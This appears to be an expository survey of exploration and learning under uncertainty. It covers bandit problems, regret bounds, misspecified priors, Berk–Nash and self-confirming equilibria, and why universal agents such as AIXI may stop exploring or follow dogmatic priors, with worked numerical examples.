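This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler number, measures how quickly results from the worse treatment show that its rate is not θ*. For rates of 60% and 80% it is about 0.105. The formula then gives about 132 patients on the worse treatment out of a million, and about 264 out of a trillion. Kelly's rule would give the worse treatment to about 333,000 of the first million.

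The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, a treatment cures 60% of patients, and the rule stops using it after m trials. In the second, the same treatment cures slightly more than 80% and is the best one. The same poor results would occur there by bad luck with probability roughly e^(−mI). The rule would then give the wrong treatment to nearly all n patients, so the expected number of mistakes in the second world is about n × e^(−mI). To keep this number small, m must be close to ln n / I.

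The same reasoning explains the prospector's numbers. In his problem I is ln 2, so ln n / I is the base-2 logarithm of n, or about 10 when n = 1,000. When δ is 0.999, he tolerates ten empty days, and his chance of abandoning a good creek is about one in a thousand. A patient discounting agent thus experiments about as much as a low-regret rule would over 1 / (1 − δ) periods.

The prospector with δ = 0.999 never returns, so if the creek is good, his expected regret grows by about 0.0003 nuggets per day forever. After a million days it comes to about 290 nuggets, but this hardly matters to him because he gives practically no weight to days that distant. A rule that meets Lai and Robbins's condition must instead keep returning to every inferior arm, though less and less often. In the 60% and 80% example, the total number of patients treated grows by about 11% between one trial of the worse treatment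 and the next.

Robbins had already proposed a simple way to do this for two arms in 1952. The agent tries each arm at increasingly rare times fixed in advance, and otherwise picks the arm with the higher average so far. If the schedule assigned one arm to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, that arm would get 1,000 compulsory trials among the first million patients. The agent's average reward approaches the maximum, but Lai and Robbins observe that the best schedule depends on the unknown success rates.

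Their own rule lets the data set the schedule. It takes each arm in turn and compares an upper confidence bound for that arm with the estimated mean of the current leader. If the bound is at least as high, the agent tries the arm, and otherwise it uses the leader. For normally distributed rewards with a known standard deviation σ, the bound after i trials of an arm in n periods is approximately

average reward of the arm + σ√(2 ln n / i).

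The bound of an unused arm rises as n grows, even though the agent has learned nothing new about it. Eventually it passes the leader's estimate, and the agent tries the arm again. A Gittins index has no term that grows with n, so an unused arm's index never rises to bring a discounting agent back.

Lai and Robbins prove that their rule attains the lower bound, but both results describe what happens as n grows without limit. Jacko computes the regret of Bayes-optimal policies for trials of fixed size and finds that it doesn't always grow with the number of patients. For treatments that cure 70% and 90% of patients, regret doesn't increase as the trial grows from 660 to 1,200.

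### Horizons that end and horizons that grow

The prospector may instead know that he has exactly T days left and count them all equally. If r days remain, including today, panning is worthwhile when his belief is above

s / (h[1 + (r − 1)(h − s)]).

This cutoff rises as the end approaches, because he has fewer days left to benefit from a nugget. With 10, 100 and 1,000 days in total, he leaves after 3, 7 and 10 empty days. These numbers are almost the same as for δ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The discounted weights 1, δ, δ², ... add up to 1 / (1 − δ), which is called the effective horizon. A discounting agent experiments about as much as one with that many equally weighted periods.

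An agent that has to fix the length of its experiment in advance must experiment for longer. Jacko cites a result of Cheng, Su and Berry for a doctor who gives two treatments equally often to the first N of T patients and then gives the rest whichever did better. If her priors are uniform, the best N is close to √(2T) for large T. She should therefore experiment on about 200 of 20,000 patients, or 2,000 of two million.

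A longer horizon also makes an agent more selective. Berry and colleagues show that with an endless supply of untried arms and uniform priors, the lowest achievable proportion of failures over n trials is between about √2 / √n and 2 / √n. This is about 14% to 20% for 100 trials and 1.4% to 2% for 10,000.

A discounting agent's effective horizon stays fixed over time, while the horizon relevant to regret keeps growing. We can make the prospector's horizon grow too by setting his δ on day t to 1 − 1/t and having him plan each day as if that δ would last forever. His effective horizon on day t is then t days. If he finds nothing, he pans on days 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 85 and so on, with each interval about twice as long as the last. He never abandons the creek permanently, so he finds gold with probability one if the creek is good. His expected loss rises by only about 0.2 each time the number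 of days doubles, whether the creek is good or bad.

Berry and Fristedt's theorem that an agent never returns to an arm it has optimally left doesn't apply here, because their condition on the weights rules out a lengthening horizon. An agent whose horizon lengthens is also inconsistent over time. On day 10 it plans to stay away forever after another empty day, but on day 21 it changes its mind.

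### A chain of short visits

Impatience can come from a short horizon instead of discounting. For example, many customers may each choose between the same options a few times, reading earlier customers' reviews but ignoring the benefit of their own reviews to later customers. Each customer then considers only their own few choices, even though the group will keep choosing for a long time.

Suppose a series of visitors come to the creek for ten days each, and each visitor knows everything that earlier ones found. The first visitor leaves the creek after three empty days. The second starts with the first visitor's final belief of 1/9 but has ten days ahead of her, just enough to make one more day of panning worthwhile. If that day is empty, the belief falls to 1/17, and no later visitor ever pans. A thousand visitors therefore give up after four empty days in total, while a single prospector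 who stayed for the same 10,000 days would give up after thirteen. When the creek is good, the visitors miss it one time in 16, compared with one time in 8,192 for the prospector.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that this kind of failure is typical. In its model, each agent makes m choices in a row between two arms with unknown success rates and independent Beta priors (a standard family that includes the uniform prior). Each agent sees the full history and follows the policy that is Bayes-optimal for its own m choices. Using an arm carries a small penalty and agents can skip a turn, so they don't explore when they have nothing to gain.

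For any fixed m, there is a positive probability that one arm is better by a definite margin and yet the agents use it only a limited number of times. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, while Lai and Robbins's rule would keep it proportional to the logarithm of that number.

The result doesn't require agents to care about the sum of their rewards. They may care only about their best result, or only about their worst, or about any other function of the results that ignores their order, never falls when a result improves, and isn't constant. An agent who needs just one success might seem likely to try both arms. But if one arm has a long record of succeeding 60% of the time and the other looks like a 30% arm, the agent does best to try the first arm again after a failure. (Things are different if rewards aren't random. An agent with two choices who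 keeps the better result then tries both arms, and everyone after it knows which is better.)

To derive the loss, Banihashem and colleagues also have to account for agents who plan to use the neglected arm only if the other one does badly, because enough agents with such plans would eventually try it. The researchers show that, given the first kind of failure, there is at least an even chance that only a limited number of agents ever make such a plan.

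They contrast these agents with long-lived ones who face the same bandit problem together, and remark that learning failures can't happen among the long-lived agents because each can eventually learn on its own which arm is best. A discounting agent could learn this too, but may not find it worthwhile, as the prospector example shows. Long life prevents failure only if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

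They conclude that someone outside the chain has to provide the missing exploration. At the creek, this could be very cheap. After four empty days, a visitor with ten days ahead of her expects to lose about 0.09 by panning for one day. If a landlord paid her slightly more than that, she would do the trial, which would be worth about 88 in expected earnings to the remaining visitors.

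## What the agent believes after it stops experimenting

The visitors who gave up on the creek still thought it had a 1 in 17 chance of being good. They stopped because they had concluded that another day of panning wasn't worthwhile, not because they had concluded that the creek was bad.

An agent described as settling on a wrong belief may be in one of three positions. It may have a doubt that is not worth resolving. It may be almost certain of a falsehood through unusually bad luck. Or its prior may have given the truth a probability of zero, so no evidence can correct it.

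### Doubts that are not worth resolving

Most of the agents described so far are still uncertain when they stop experimenting. The doctor who saw one failure gives the new treatment a 7% chance of being good, and the gardener who leaves his dial at 5 thinks a heater and a cooler are equally likely. The agent on the broad peak even knows that a better action exists.

These beliefs are accurate on average. If half of all creeks are good and many prospectors each leave after four empty days, 1 in 17 of the creeks they abandon will be good. Like the doctor after one failure, each prospector would benefit from being told the truth (by about 0.18 nuggets on average), but he would expect to lose more than that by finding it out himself.

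### False confidence after bad luck

A more patient prospector can end up much more certain. With δ = 0.999, he leaves after ten empty days, when he gives the creek a 1 in 1,025 chance of being good. If the creek is in fact good, he leaves almost certain that it isn't.

A prior that includes the truth limits how often this can happen to an agent. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, the agent's odds against it start at (1 − w)/w. Each result changes these odds, but on average they stay the same. Suppose the doctor's new treatment is good, and her odds against that start at 1.5. A cure lowers them to 1/6 and a failure raises them to 13.5, so the average is 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.5.

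*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this for posterior odds in general. Let p(o) be the true probability of outcome o, and let r(o) be the probability the agent would give it if the true hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds against the truth by r(o)/p(o). The average of this factor is

Σₒ p(o) × r(o)/p(o) = Σₒ r(o) = 1.

(If the agent thinks some impossible outcomes are possible, the average is below 1 and the odds tend to fall.) The agent's action determines p and r, but the sum is the same for every action, so the result holds for any policy.

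*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the next step to the mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. Follow the odds until they first reach some level K, and freeze them there. Freezing doesn't raise the average, which is still at most (1 − w)/w. Every history in which the odds reached K contributes at least K to this average, and no history contributes less than zero. Therefore

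P(the odds against the truth ever reach K) ≤ (1 − w) / (wK).

An agent with an even prior (w = 0.5) has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood (K = 99), whatever policy it follows.

The earlier examples reach this limit exactly because their odds end either exactly at the stopping level or at zero. With an even prior, four empty days raise the prospector's odds against a good creek to 16, which happens with probability 1/16 if the creek is good. The doctor's chance of abandoning a good treatment is 1.5/13.5, or 1/9. In other problems the odds may jump past K, which makes the true probability smaller than the limit.

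A more patient agent is therefore less likely to abandon a good option, but more confident in its mistake when it does. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the prospector abandons a good creek far less often, but when he does, his final odds against it are 1,024 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. An impatient agent stops collecting evidence too early to become very sure of a falsehood about the option it has abandoned.

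The limit is useless if w is very small. With w = 0.001 and K = 99, it is about 10, and no probability can exceed 1. This agent's odds are bad from the start, at 999 to 1 against the truth, although evidence has at most a 1% chance of ever making them a hundred times worse.

A continuous prior has the same problem because it gives each exact value a probability of zero. We can group the values instead, but then the limit holds only on average over the group. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes this point about experiments that compare two options, where a test may miss small differences more often than its average error rate suggests.

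For example, suppose the doctor considers every cure rate equally likely and wants to know whether the new treatment cures more than 60% of patients. If it fails on the first patient, her odds against this rise from 1.5 to 5.25. Averaged over all cure rates above 60%, the chance of ever reaching those odds is at most 1.5/5.25, or about 29%. But for a treatment that cures 61% of patients, the chance is at least 39%, because it fails on the first patient that often.

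### When the prior excludes the truth

If w is zero, there is no limit. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so an agent whose misspecified prior rules out the truth will never believe it.

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if such an agent's actions don't affect what it observes, its belief concentrates on the hypotheses that fit the data best, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler number. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an agent observes a fair coin but considers only four chances of heads possible: 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%. It becomes certain of 60%, the best fit of the four. More flips only make it surer, whereas an agent misled by bad luck would recover if it kept observing.

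When the agent's actions do affect what it observes, the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on the action. Let Q(o | a) be the true probability of outcome o after action a, and let Pθ(o | a) be its probability under hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ at action a is

K(θ, a) = Σₒ Q(o | a) ln[Q(o | a) / Pθ(o | a)].

An action a is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it has the highest expected immediate reward under some belief that puts all its probability on the hypotheses with the lowest misfit at a. Esponda and Pouzo introduced this concept in 2016. In such an equilibrium, the agent's action generates data, the agent believes the hypotheses that best fit those data, and that belief leads it to choose the same action again.

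Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack give an example in which a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Success pays him an amount equal to his effort, and the effort costs him half that amount whether or not he succeeds. His true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10, so an effort of 2 earns him 0.8 on average after its cost. But he believes the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus or minus an unknown adjustment of up to 1/4 for his skill.

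If the agent makes no effort, he succeeds one time in twelve, which is exactly the rate he would expect if he had the lowest possible skill (1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12). He infers that full effort would succeed only 5/12 of the time and lose 1/6 on average, so he continues to make no effort. Whatever his prior over the possible skill levels, he has a positive chance of ending up making no effort permanently.

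### A seller whose patience hurts her

A more patient agent is more likely to find the best action if its prior is correct. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) shows that patience can have the opposite effect when the prior excludes the truth.

Their seller can charge a low, middle or high price. She thinks demand is either inelastic, meaning customers hardly react to a higher price, or elastic, meaning many leave. Demand is actually inelastic at low prices and elastic at high ones. The table gives her average profit per period, on a scale chosen to simplify the algebra.

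| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| If demand is inelastic | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| If demand is elastic | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| In truth | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

If she is nearly sure that demand is inelastic, she charges the high price. Her average profit is then 2.3 below what inelastic demand would yield but only 1.7 above what elastic demand would yield, so the evidence favours elastic demand. If she becomes nearly sure that demand is elastic, she charges the low price, and the evidence then favours inelastic demand.

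A myopic seller charges the middle price whenever her probability of inelastic demand is between 1/4 and 3/4. Her two hypotheses predict the same profit at that price, so her belief stops changing once it enters this range.

A sufficiently patient seller never charges the middle price. When she is unsure which curve she faces, she thinks she can find out from a few more observations, and that knowing will earn her 1 per period from then on. So she keeps charging the low or the high price, and her belief swings back and forth forever. She loses 1.3 per period on average, while the myopic seller loses 0.3 once her belief has settled.

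The model is in continuous time, where a discount rate r corresponds to δ = e⁻ʳ per period. The critical rate is 6/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of profit over one period. If σ is 10, the critical rate is 0.06, so her belief settles if δ is below about 0.94 and never settles if it is above.

Aghion and colleagues proved that the value of further learning goes to zero for an optimal agent, but their result assumes the agent's prior is right about what it will observe. The patient seller always expects to gain something from another experiment.

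Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack argue that a Bayesian seller who keeps changing her mind need not reject both of her hypotheses, because such swings are unlikely under them but never impossible. They add that their analysis could also describe what a less strictly Bayesian seller does before she decides to test her model.

### Which mistakes can last

Not every Berk–Nash equilibrium can be a final outcome. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack prove that if several hypotheses fit an action's results equally well but predict them differently, the agent eventually abandons the action unless it is optimal under each hypothesis. If some of these hypotheses predict the same results for the action, it need only be optimal under some belief over that group.

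In one example, a monopolist charges $5 and half of her customers buy. She believes she faces one of two demand curves, and that at this price either 3/8 or 5/8 of customers buy. $5 is the best price only if the share is 5/8. Each purchase moves her belief toward 5/8 and each refusal moves it toward 3/8. Because the two are equally common, her belief wanders, and sooner or later she is confident enough in the 3/8 curve to lower her price.

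Conversely, if an action is the only best choice under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses, an agent that starts close enough to such a belief will probably stay with that action forever, however patient it is.

For the same reason, an agent with a misspecified prior can abandon the best arm with probability one. Suppose the standard treatment cures 40% of patients and the new one cures 50%, but the doctor thinks the new one cures either 25% or 75%. The two figures fit equally well, so her belief depends only on the number of failures minus the number of cures. This difference behaves like tails minus heads in a series of fair coin tosses, and it eventually reaches every number. For every δ below 1, a large enough difference makes her abandon the new treatment, and she therefore does so with probability one.

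If the treatment really cured 75% of patients, the probability that failures would ever outnumber cures by three would be only 1/27, and it would be even lower for a larger required lead. Patience helps a doctor whose prior includes the true cure rate, but here the prior excludes it, so patience only delays the mistake.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two hypotheses that may both be wrong. Suppose one hypothesis is that arm A gives an average reward of 1 and arm B gives 0, and the other is the reverse. If the true averages are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, each arm's rewards support the hypothesis that this arm is better. The agent eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis, and by chance it may settle on A, the worse arm.

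If the arms actually yield 0.3 and 0.4, each arm's rewards are evidence against the hypothesis under which that arm is better, and the agent switches between the arms forever. In both cases it can keep losing reward at a constant rate. Dai and colleagues expect that with a longer list of wrong hypotheses, the agent's belief will more often settle on one or a few of them than keep moving among them all.

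Two other recent papers examine where such errors might appear. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) covers problems in which actions also change the agent's circumstances. It computes an equilibrium by searching for the model that best fits the data produced by the policy that is optimal under that model. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies whether people with wrong models could persist in a population. It compares what they actually earn in games with what others earn.

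### Self-confirming equilibrium

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack note that if the prior includes the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is the same as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent is right about the results of its own action.

In the equilibria that *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes, players are right about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the existing seller to start a price war. If the seller would have tolerated a competitor, the firm is making a mistake, but it gets no evidence of this while it stays out.

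In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do. Fudenberg and Levine also looked for conditions under which the two kinds of equilibrium lead to the same play. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, later gave a counterexample to one of their theorems on this question.

A false belief is more likely to last if it discourages action. In *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (2008), Fudenberg and Levine consider a policy maker who wrongly expects a new policy to succeed, adopts it, and learns from the results that the belief was wrong. A policy maker who wrongly expects the policy to fail doesn't try it and may never find out. The doctor's two possible errors differ in the same way.

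An agent in a self-confirming equilibrium would never find an error in its records, however long it checked, but an agent whose prior excludes the truth sometimes would. The myopic seller who charges the middle price loses 0.3 per period, although she expected to break even under both hypotheses. An ordinary statistical test would eventually reject both, but Bayes' rule doesn't, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, and they fit the data equally badly. The worker who makes no effort sees no sign of error, because he succeeds exactly as often as he expects.

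Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers players who suspect that all their hypotheses are only approximations and guard against being wrong. More informative feedback reduces the number of outcomes these players can settle into. Greater caution does not consistently increase or reduce that number.

### Is it irrational to stop?

It can be rational to adopt a policy that might abandon the best option forever. The prospector with δ = 0.9 accepts a 1 in 32 chance of this because he expects to earn less if he never leaves.

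After the fourth empty day he repeats the calculation and reaches the same decision, so he never has to force himself to follow a plan he no longer believes in. It would be stranger for him to choose the plan that he expects will earn less, just to avoid one kind of mistake.

This is a good defence of the policy given his prior, but it doesn't justify the prior. His figure of 1 in 32 assumes the creek is equally likely to be good or bad. If 90% of creeks in the region were in fact good, he would abandon a good creek about 5.6% of the time. He would still approve of leaving after four empty days, whereas someone who knew the true proportion would stay for up to seven.

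An agent's approval of its own policy also doesn't settle a disagreement with someone else. The doctors with priors of 0.4 and 0.05 make opposite choices about the new treatment, and each approves of her own. Some priors, called dogmatic, make an agent follow an arbitrary policy by leading it to expect that any deviation will be punished forever.

Formenti describes an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that any single prior is partly arbitrary when the agent has no past frequencies or real symmetry to base it on. It may then be more rational for the agent to admit that its information doesn't determine a prior.

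That admission won't necessarily make the agent experiment more. Under a well-known rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, such an agent judges each plan by its worst expected result over a set of priors. A doctor who accepts every prior from 0.05 to 0.4 would judge a trial of the new treatment by the 0.05 prior, and so would never try the treatment.

A broader prior does not always help either. Esponda and Pouzo explain that when the set of possible hypotheses is rich enough, a prior can be spread widely over it and still give zero probability to every hypothesis whose predictions are close enough to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent may then never learn the truth, even though its prior appears to rule out very little.

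An agent can badly misjudge its own policy, as the patient seller does in the three-price example. She starts out certain that her belief will settle on the correct demand curve, and she accepts losses now because she expects to earn 1 per period once it does. In fact, her belief never settles, and she keeps charging two prices that both lose money.

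## Universal agents such as AIXI

The seller who kept switching between two losing prices had a prior that excluded the true demand curve. An agent can avoid her problem by using a prior that excludes almost nothing. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. It is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments, meaning those where a computer program could generate the responses to the agent's actions. AIXI isn't computable, so nobody can build it, but researchers use it as an idealized model of a very capable learner.

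### A prior over every computable environment

As *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes, the agent takes an action a in each period and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

An environment ν gives the probability of each possible percept after any history and action. AIXI doesn't know which environment is the true one, so it averages their predictions:

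ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a), summed over all ν.

The average ξ is called the mixture. Before any evidence, the weight of ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long starts with about one in a million. Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after every percept.

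AIXI chooses its actions by Bellman's equation, with the history in place of the belief:

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [ r + δ V(hae) ].

Here hae is the history extended by the new action and percept. AIXI takes the action that attains the maximum. The maximum is outside the average over environments because the agent must choose one action without knowing which environment it is in.

Three assumptions that make bandit problems manageable no longer hold for universal agents such as AIXI. The options may not be independent, since choosing one can change what all the others do. Experiments may not be repeatable, since the agent may break something it can't repair. And the agent considers more than a short list of hypotheses. The larger set protects it from a misspecified prior as long as the real world is computable, but whatever the agent has seen, some of its hypotheses will match on the whole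 record and differ on the actions it hasn't tried.

Such a broad prior works very well for an agent that only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the result that when a sequence is computable and has no randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter warned in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no similar bound can hold for an agent that acts.

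### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would at least do well on average in the long run. At each point in the history, the agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value still attainable from there and the value of its own policy. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over time goes to zero in every environment it considers.

Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report his result that no Bayesian agent with a static prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in a class that contains all computable environments. The agent fixes a static prior at the start and changes it only by Bayes' rule. The key step in Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

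A constructed example with two buttons shows why. The left button pays 0.5 in every period, and AIXI has pressed it for so long that it is practically certain this will continue. The right button has paid 0 whenever AIXI has tried it. With δ = 0.9, pressing left forever is worth 5. Pressing right once and then returning to the left button is worth 4.5 if nothing new happens. If something better turns up, the most it could be worth is 10, from a reward of 1 in every period. Let q be the probability AIXI gives to that. Trying the right button again is worthwhile only if

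10q + 4.5(1 − q) ≥ 5,

which means q must be at least 1/11.

AIXI cannot go on expecting a surprise with probability 1/11 if the surprise never comes. Suppose the right button always pays 0 and the shortest program for this environment is 100 bits long. That program assigns probability 1 to everything AIXI sees, so the probability AIXI assigns to the whole record can never fall below the program's initial weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But each time AIXI presses the button expecting a surprise with probability at least 1/11 and gets 0, the record's probability falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value. AIXI can therefore make at most 727 such presses. A similar argument limits tests that take several presses in a row.

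Making AIXI more patient raises the limit but does not remove it. At δ = 0.999, the required probability falls to 1/1,001, and AIXI might press the right button up to about 69,000 times before giving up on it.

A second environment is identical to the plain one until some date after AIXI's last press of the right button. From that date on, the right button gives a reward of 1. A program for this environment only has to add the date, so the environment is computable and AIXI gave it a positive weight from the beginning. AIXI sees the same history in both environments and therefore acts the same way in both. It keeps pressing left forever for a reward of 0.5 per period, although after that date it could get 1 per period by switching to the right button.

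Rothschild's seller needed an unlucky run of customers to settle on the wrong price. The second environment has no randomness, so AIXI is certain to end up on the wrong button. It errs because the unused option changes. AIXI considers environments in which the right button could improve on any day, so it may return to that button several times, as the prospector kept returning to a creek that could change. But each press that shows no improvement lowers the weight of these environments, and once their combined weight is below 1/11, AIXI has no reason to return.

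The example assumes that AIXI trusts the left button. Orseau's theorem doesn't need that assumption because it covers every static prior. The theorem shows that some computable environment produces a failure, but it doesn't establish how common the failures are.

No agent could avoid some of this difficulty. In the example, every press of the right button lowers the value of the agent's position by a tenth, from 5 to 4.5. An agent that keeps pressing it now and then never settles at the best value in the plain environment, while an agent that stops fails in the second one. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of environments to prove that no agent can converge fully to the best value in every computable environment, if its discounting is computable. Averaging over time gives a weaker requirement, which an agent can meet while experimenting forever if its experiments become rarer and rarer.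 For any constant δ, they construct an agent that explores in this way and meets the averaged requirement, which AIXI does not. Like AIXI, this agent isn't computable.

Even that agent works only if its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives period k a weight of 1/[k(k + 1)], so that at any period t half of the remaining weight lies beyond period 2t. In their example, the agent can find a reward only by taking an inferior action t times in a row, starting at period t. Repeating such tests forever takes up a lasting share of the agent's life, but an agent that stops testing may miss the reward. With this discounting, no agent is optimal, even on average.

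Orseau's second paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concludes that AIXI can be suboptimal in this sense but that its behaviour is still the most rational. As with the prospector, the defence is that another press isn't worthwhile by AIXI's own beliefs.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is too generous in presenting the end of exploration as something natural that happens once AIXI is sufficiently certain about its environment. In the example, AIXI is certain about what the left button does, but it may be wrong about the right one forever. Leike and Hutter state the general position that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take. It ends up in something like the self-confirming equilibrium that economists describe.

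### The dogmatic prior

In the two-button example, AIXI tried the right button before giving up on it. Leike and Hutter construct priors that can prevent even the first experiment. These "dogmatic" priors can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, even a bad one, as long as π earns some reward.

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary AIXI prior and its mixture ξ. They add an environment that gives every percept the same probability as ξ does for as long as the agent follows the policy π. From the agent's first deviation, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. They assign this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the result is formally as good a universal prior as the original.

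The theorem uses a scale on which a reward of 1 in every period has a value of 1. After any history in which the agent has followed π, if the value of π under ξ from then on is above ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one under the new prior.

If the agent continues with π, it expects the same rewards in the punishing environment as in the original mixture ξ, so its expected value is more than ε. If it deviates, it receives no reward in the punishing environment. Since ξ has only ε / (1 + ε) of the total weight and a value of at most 1, deviating is worth less than ε.

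Suppose π is "always press left", the left button gives an average reward of 0.3, and a deviation could earn at most 1 per period. If the agent assigns probability p to the punishing environment, deviating is worth at most 1 − p. Any p above 0.7 therefore keeps it on the left button. With ε = 0.25, Leike and Hutter's construction gives p = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so a deviation is worth at most 0.2. The agent presses left forever, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

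An agent that follows π never tests the threat of punishment. The punishing environment and ξ give the same probability to everything that can happen while the agent presses left, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of punishment. A single reward from the right button would refute the punishing environment.

This is the same mechanism that kept the seller at $1. Pressing left is uninformative about whether deviations bring punishment, and the agent's belief about that question is confounding, though the agent may still learn a great deal about the left button. The seller's trap depended on two demand curves happening to cross, but this one is built into the prior, which contains a hypothesis designed to agree with the others as long as the agent follows π. Ville's limit on false confidence doesn't help if the truth starts with a tiny weight.

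The agent may deviate from π if π's expected reward falls close to zero, because it then has little to lose. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. If its dogma π gets every third bit right, the agent earns 1/3 per period and stays with π, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent that looks only one period ahead escapes the dogma just before a bit that π will get wrong, because it expects no reward from π in that period and has nothing to lose by deviating.

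Such priors also make it hard to call AIXI intelligent without qualification. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that scores a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior, and that under a suitable prior, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

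### When a mistake is permanent

Patience helped the doctor because a bad trial affected only one patient. It doesn't help the dogmatic agent, which believes that a single action could permanently lower the reward it can attain.

Suppose an experiment raises the agent's reward by g in every period with probability w, and otherwise lowers it by l in every period. Its expected discounted gain is

[wg − (1 − w)l] / (1 − δ).

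This is positive exactly when wg is greater than (1 − w)l, whatever δ is. A more patient agent gives more weight to both the possible gain and the possible loss, in the same proportion. The dogmatic agent in the example stands to gain 0.7 or lose 0.3, so it should deviate only if w is above 0.3, the same threshold as before.

In intermediate cases, where the loss lasts for n periods, the experiment is worthwhile when w / (1 − w) is greater than (l/g)(1 − δⁿ). The table gives the smallest w that makes the experiment worthwhile when g and l are both 0.4, as they were for the doctor, and one trial settles the question.

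| δ | Loss lasts 1 period | Loss lasts 100 periods | Loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.388 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.087 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

Patience makes an agent more willing to experiment only once its horizon is long compared with the time it needs to recover.

Testing everything first and choosing afterwards also fails when losses are irreversible. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats Hutter's example of two environments. In one, the first action α leads to a reward of 0 forever and β to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two are swapped. The agent must make its first move without evidence, and nothing it learns afterwards can undo the result. Whatever it does, in one of the two environments it loses a full unit of reward in every period. *A Strongly Asymptotically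 Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) observes that, for this reason, no agent can guarantee bounded regret across many environments that differ in which actions are fatal.

Bandit problems never have this feature. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that any class of bandit problems is learnable, meaning that suitable policies bring the agent's average loss to zero in every problem of the class as δ approaches 1. The two environments in Hutter's example alone form a class that isn't learnable.

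Leike's thesis gives a condition, recoverability, under which a good learner's average regret vanishes. An environment is recoverable if an agent that switches from the worst policy to the best one loses less and less, the later it switches, compared with an agent that followed the best policy throughout. This condition is demanding when δ is constant, because the horizon then stays the same length and the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. If the horizon grows, many problems meet the condition as long as the agent can always get back to where it was.

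Leike and Hutter mention an exception to their negative results. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can return to any situation, and the next situation depends only on the present one and the action. The Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best value in these environments if the horizon grows without limit. Dogmatic priors are harmless there because no environment in that class contains a permanent punishment.

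### Whether a natural prior avoids the problem

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. The length of a program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, which acts as the programming language, and a dogmatic prior requires a machine on which a strange, punishing environment has a very short program. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural.

In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a participant replies that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be a right one for a particular person, and it would surely not favour any single world so strongly that it blocked reasonable exploration. On this view, an agent with that prior would not need a special training period in which its designers force it to explore.

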